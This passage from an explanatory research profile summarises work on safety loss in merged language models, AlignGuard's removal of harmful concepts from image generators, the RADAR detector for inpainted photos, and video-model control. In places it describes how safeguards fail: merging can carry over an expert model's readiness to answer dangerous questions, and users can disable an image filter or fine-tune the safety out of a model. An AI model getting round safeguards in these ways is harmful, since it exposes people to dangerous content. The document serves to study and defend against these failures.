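$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_t \lambda_t\,(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

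If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.70 in a biology expert, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, its value in the merged model is 0.60. This addition can transfer the expert's tendency to answer dangerous questions along with its knowledge of biology.

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), with Pizzati as third of seven authors, measured this effect and tried to reduce it in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They treated safety as one more skill for the merged model to keep. An uncensored model wrote harmful questions, the models in the merge answered them, and a safety classifier picked out the refusals. The expert models also wrote and answered questions about their own subjects. The researchers then used an evolutionary search, broadly similar to the one that had tuned Pizzati's raindrops, to look for the values of $\lambda$ that made the merged model best reproduce both sets of answers.

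In one test, they merged Llama 3, a general model with good safety training, and OpenBioLLM, a model specialized in biology with little safety training. They counted how often each model gave a safe answer to 1,733 harmful prompts.

| Model | Safe answers | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| OpenBioLLM | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| Merged, settings tuned by hand | 89.3% | 74.1% |
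| Merged, search with biology data | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| Merged, search with biology and safety data | 96.0% | 73.6% |

The safety data restored most of the safety lost in the merge, with almost no loss of performance in biology. Results were weaker in other merges. Merging Mistral (91.5% safe answers) with a science expert (64.8%) produced a model that gave 61.6% safe answers. The safety data raised this to 78.1%, still well below Mistral alone. In a merge of three models, it raised the share of safe answers from 49.1% to 76.6%, but careful tuning by hand had already reached 76.5%.

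Part of the damage may come from poor tuning data. Replacing the generated biology questions with real ones from existing benchmarks raised the share of safe answers from 79.8% to 89.7% for the search without safety data.

The method needs at least one safe model in the merge, and all the models must share the same architecture and chat format. Hammoud and colleagues also warn users not to assume that the merged model is perfectly safe. Their safety score is also flawed, because a model that refused every request would get 100%. The biology test would catch that model, but not one that refused harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

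*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) found a related problem in merged models. They still refused 81% to 85% of attempts to trick them, but they lost much of their ability to recognise what was dangerous. Their accuracy on CARES, a medical safety test, fell to 12.9% or lower.

Merging can also protect a model, depending on which models are merged. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) showed that merging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version limits the loss of safety, without extra safety data. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), by contrast, merging a model trained to follow instructions with its untuned base model lowered its score on a test of toxic language.

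## What has he done at MBZUAI on image safety, edited images and video?

Anyone who downloads an open image generator can switch off a prompt filter such as Latent Guard, so Pizzati's next safety project changed the generator itself. He has also helped build a detector for edited photographs. MBZUAI describes video generation as his main subject and lists safety as a further interest.

### Removing harmful concepts from a generator

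In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained image generators to respond to harmful prompts with harmless pictures. Runtao Liu had also led Latent Guard, and Pizzati was again the last author, now affiliated with both Oxford and MBZUAI. The team first posted the paper as *SafetyDPO* in December 2024 and presented it at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference, in October 2025 (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

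Concept removal changes a generator so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. Most earlier methods adjust the weights of a finished model until a word such as "nudity" no longer produces the matching picture. These methods can handle a few concepts, but according to Liu and colleagues, they all degrade the model once the number passes about 100. The researchers don't explain why. A likely reason is that the weights behind a harmful concept also help to draw harmless things, so the damage from each removal adds up. Whether something is harmful also depends on context, since a knife is harmless in a picture of a kitchen but not in one of an attack.

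AlignGuard learns from pairs of pictures instead of a list of forbidden words. A language model wrote unsafe prompts about the 723 concepts in CoPro, the Latent Guard dataset, and a harmless rewrite of each prompt. The generator the team wanted to make safe then made a picture from each prompt. Many of the original CoPro prompts were too mild to produce unsafe pictures, so the team gave the language model blunter instructions. The new dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs, of which the team kept 8,000 for testing.

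The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models. It shows a model two outputs and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. For a diffusion model, let $\ell(x,p)$ be the error when the model predicts the noise in picture $x$ with prompt $p$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x,p)$ the error of a frozen copy of the original model. With $x^+$ as the preferred picture and $x^-$ as the rejected one, the loss is

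$$L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+,x^-,p) = -\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}})(x^+,p) - (\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}})(x^-,p)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then lowers the error on the preferred picture by 0.02 and raises it on the rejected one by 0.03. With $\beta = 20$ (made-up values), the loss drops to 0.31.

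AlignGuard adds two such losses together. If $x_S$ and $x_U$ are the safe and unsafe pictures, and $p_S$ and $p_U$ their prompts, then

$$L_{\text{align}} = L_{\text{DPO}}(x_S,x_U,p_U), \qquad L_{\text{con}} = L_{\text{DPO}}(x_S,x_U,p_S)$$

The first term trains the model to draw the safe picture for the unsafe prompt. On its own, this would also teach the model to ignore what users ask for. The second term counters that by rewarding the same safe picture when the prompt describes it. Without the second term, pictures matched their prompts less well and the share of unsafe ones rose from 0.07 to 0.16.

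Language models usually learn to refuse harmful requests, so the authors also tried the visual equivalent of a refusal. When the preferred output was a black image, 21% of the pictures were still unsafe, compared with 16% when it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top. Using the paired safe picture as the preferred output worked best, and the trained model also tends to keep the layout of the scene while leaving out the harmful part.

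### Seven experts and one merged model

Retraining all of a generator's weights is expensive. Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only a few columns, and $A$ has the same number of rows. This number, called the rank, was 4 in AlignGuard. At that rank, if $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 8,000.

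The team trained a separate LoRA, or "expert", for each of seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activities. Training each expert for Stable Diffusion took about two hours on one graphics card. The experts also affected categories other than their own. For example, the hate expert reduced sexual content more than the sexual-content expert did, perhaps because prompts in different categories lead to similar pictures.

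Running seven experts side by side would multiply the computation needed for each image, so a new method, Co-Merge, combines them into one model. The language-model merges that Pizzati had worked on at Oxford added up weighted changes from every model, whereas Co-Merge picks one expert for each neuron. It runs 100 unsafe prompts through all the experts and records which expert's version of each neuron responds most strongly to each prompt. The expert that most often has the strongest response supplies that neuron's weights. The counts below are made up and use three experts and ten prompts.

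| Neuron | Hate wins | Sexual wins | Violence wins | Copied from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Violence |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Sexual |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Hate |

The third neuron comes entirely from the hate expert, although that expert won only four times out of ten. This rule is crude, but it worked well. In each category, between 4% and 9% of the merged model's pictures were unsafe, compared with 16% to 22% for a single LoRA trained on all the data. Simply averaging the experts preserved image quality slightly better than Co-Merge, but 14% of the pictures were unsafe overall, compared with 7% for Co-Merge.

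A developer can add the merged correction to the weights and release only the result. Users then have no separate filter to delete, and the model runs as fast as before. This helps with new releases but not with Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose unaligned weights are already circulating. Someone could also fine-tune the safe version on harmful images. Pizzati and his co-authors had conceded this weakness of open models in their position paper.

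### How well the results hold up

The main measure was again the inappropriate probability (IP). The researchers also checked image quality on 3,000 ordinary captions with FID, where lower is better, and CLIPScore, which is higher when images match their prompts more closely. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | CLIPScore | FID | IP, I2P | IP, Unsafe Diffusion | IP, CoProV2 |
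|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 33.52 | 69.77 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| AlignGuard | 32.32 | 70.96 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ESD-u | 29.61 | 72.98 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SLD | 32.24 | 71.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| UCE | 32.01 | 72.01 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are the stronger tests, because their prompts were written by people and were not in AlignGuard's training data. AlignGuard also lowered the IP from 0.41 to 0.06 on 200 concepts missing from that data. On SDXL, a larger generator, the IP fell by similar amounts, but the FID rose more, from 68.90 to 75.20.

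The scores come from two classifiers, Q16 for inappropriate images in general and NudeNet for nudity. Both flag some harmless images and miss some harmful ones. Pictures from ordinary captions have an IP of 0.06, so AlignGuard's 0.07 on CoProV2 is close to the lowest score that a working generator could get. Without human ratings, it's hard to tell how many of the pictures still flagged are harmful, or how many harmful ones the classifiers missed.

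The comparison with other methods is also less even than it looks in the table. AlignGuard was trained on prompts and pictures covering all 723 concepts, while the other three methods received only the names of the seven categories because, according to the paper, they "collapsed" when given the full list. UCE's CLIPScore fell to 3.06, so its pictures had almost nothing to do with their prompts. Its IP on CoProV2 was just 0.02 because it could no longer draw what was asked, harmful or not. But SLD, which steers each image away from unwanted content as it forms, did not collapse. With 723 concepts, its IP on CoProV2 was 0.28 and its CLIPScore was 32.49, slightly above AlignGuard's. The results show that AlignGuard removes more harmful content than SLD, but not that every earlier method collapses with 723 concepts.

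Liu and colleagues also conclude that AlignGuard benefits from more data, but their figures support this only weakly. IP was 0.10 with a tenth of the training data, 0.16 with a quarter, 0.17 with half and 0.07 with all of it. CLIPScore stayed near 27 for the three smaller sets, then jumped to 32.32. Neither measure improved steadily with more data, and differences between individual training runs may account for part of the pattern. In the team's own tests, AlignGuard was also more robust than ESD-u to prompts that disguise a harmful request.

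Two outside evaluations from 2026 are more critical, though both come from researchers with competing methods. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with sexual prompts, including disguised ones. On average, 36.5% of attempts produced an unsafe picture, compared with 12.2% for their own method. Their method had an advantage because they trained it specifically on sexual content, using prompts from CoPro, while AlignGuard covers seven kinds of harm.

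Yousaf and colleagues also argue that FID and CLIPScore miss errors such as the wrong number of dogs or a vase of the wrong colour. They used TIFA, a test in which a vision model answers detailed questions about each picture. AlignGuard scored 75.9, a modest drop from the original generator's 79.1, and Yousaf and colleagues' own method dropped slightly more.

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, found a larger effect on ordinary pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard raised the FID from 32.34 to 38.82, a 20% increase, where the original paper had found less than 2%. Their own method rewrites risky prompts and checks the finished image without changing the generator. All nine IP values their table gives for AlignGuard are identical to those in the original paper. Lee and colleagues may have copied them, so the values shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

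In the same table, Latent Guard scored 0.06 on CoProV2, 0.16 on I2P and 0.10 on Unsafe Diffusion, roughly level with AlignGuard, and its FID was only 33.59. Latent Guard, the older and cheaper method, may be just as good where a company runs the generator on its own servers and can keep a filter switched on. Liu and colleagues recommend using both methods for hosted models.

### Finding the edited part of a photograph

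Neither method helps with pictures that someone has already altered. *Towards Reliable Identification of Diffusion-based Image Manipulations* (Costanzino, Bayliss and colleagues, 2025) is about inpainting, in which a user marks part of a real photograph and a diffusion model fills it with new content. Alex Costanzino of the University of Bologna did the work while visiting Oxford. Four of his co-authors were from the BBC's AI team, and Pizzati was the last author. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in September 2025, according to Pizzati's website.

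Many earlier detectors had learned from Photoshop-style edits, such as copying and pasting, or from the output of only a few diffusion models. Costanzino and colleagues used ten open inpainting models to edit 15,000 photographs. For each photograph, one program listed the objects in the scene and wrote a caption, and another traced the outline of one object, such as a duck on a pond. Each model then filled in the outline, with the caption as its prompt. This produced 150,000 edited images and an exact record of which pixels had changed. In some images they used a random shape instead of an outline, so that the detector would not just learn to pick out objects.

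The detector, RADAR, divides an image into small patches and processes them with two existing vision models, which stay frozen during training. DINOv2 captures what objects are present, and Depth Anything V2 captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Their outputs can reveal different signs of editing, such as the wrong texture or broken perspective. A small network combines these outputs through cross-attention, the mechanism also used in Latent Guard, and a final layer gives every pixel a probability of having been edited.

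Training also uses a contrastive loss, which sorts patches into three groups. The first contains patches from untouched photographs. The second contains patches from inside edited areas, whichever model made the edit, which pushes RADAR towards traces that different models have in common. The third contains patches from edited images but outside the edited area. These look unchanged, but most diffusion models compress and rebuild the whole picture, which slightly alters even the parts the user didn't edit.

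To decide whether an image as a whole is edited, RADAR averages the highest 1% of the values it assigns to pixels, which means 10,000 pixels in a million-pixel picture. It classifies the image as edited if the average is above 0.5. This lets RADAR catch small edits, but one small false alarm can also make it label a genuine photograph as edited.

### Results on seen and unseen editing models

The team's benchmark, BBC-PAIR, covers 28 editing models. Ten are the open models from the training set, ten are versions of such models that users customised with LoRAs, and eight are commercial services, including Adobe Firefly and DALL-E 2. The commercial group also includes three older test sets. In the table, accuracy is the share of images correctly classified as edited or genuine. IoU, the overlap between the area marked as edited and the area actually edited, is calculated only for edited images.

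| Test images | RADAR accuracy | Best rival accuracy | RADAR IoU | Best rival IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models seen in training | 0.931 | 0.598 | 0.600 | 0.536 |
| Customised models | 0.773 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Unseen models | 0.709 | 0.679 | 0.450 | 0.447 |

RADAR's large lead in the first row is largely due to training on the same ten models, as the authors acknowledge. They argue that this is sensible because open models are widely used and anyone can generate training data with them. On models it wasn't trained on, RADAR's lead in accuracy shrinks to three points, and it misjudges almost three in ten images. Two rivals also scored slightly higher there on F1, another measure of how well the marked area fits.

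In experiments with a tenth of the data, training on one editing model instead of ten lowered RADAR's accuracy on unseen models from 0.689 to 0.623, and removing the contrastive loss lowered it to 0.670. The third group of patches made little difference in these experiments, and RADAR was slightly more accurate on customised models without it (0.694 against 0.678). Using only one of the two vision models reduced accuracy to little better than chance.

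An independent team has since used RADAR in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026), which combines it with six other detectors and uses language models to decide which results to rely on. The paper's worked examples include two genuine photographs, one of zebras and one of a cow against a sunset. RADAR gave both the maximum score of 1.0 and marked the animals' bodies as edited. GPT-5, which made the final decision, overruled RADAR both times. It attributed the zebra error to the animals' high-contrast stripes, but this is a language model's guess that nobody tested.

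These two examples show that a maximum score from RADAR doesn't prove tampering, though they can't establish how often it makes such mistakes. This matters to a news organisation checking a picture before it publishes. False alarms were also the main problem when the seven detectors were used together. When Li and colleagues combined the scores by a fixed rule on unfamiliar images, the system caught every manipulated picture but recognised only 7% of the genuine ones. With GPT-5 as judge, it recognised 82% of the genuine pictures and caught 86% of the manipulated ones.

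### Controlling and testing video models

On his website, Pizzati describes his current research as the control of video models, including their physical consistency, creative uses and safety. DiTFlow, which CVPR accepted in 2025, is a control method that transfers motion from one video to another.

LikePhys, accepted at ICLR 2026, tests video models for physical plausibility. In his doctoral work on rain, Pizzati had used physics to guide the generator.

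His other recent work includes MALT, a December 2024 preprint on training several language models to work together. In March 2026 he announced two more preprints on his website, without giving their titles, and said more would follow.
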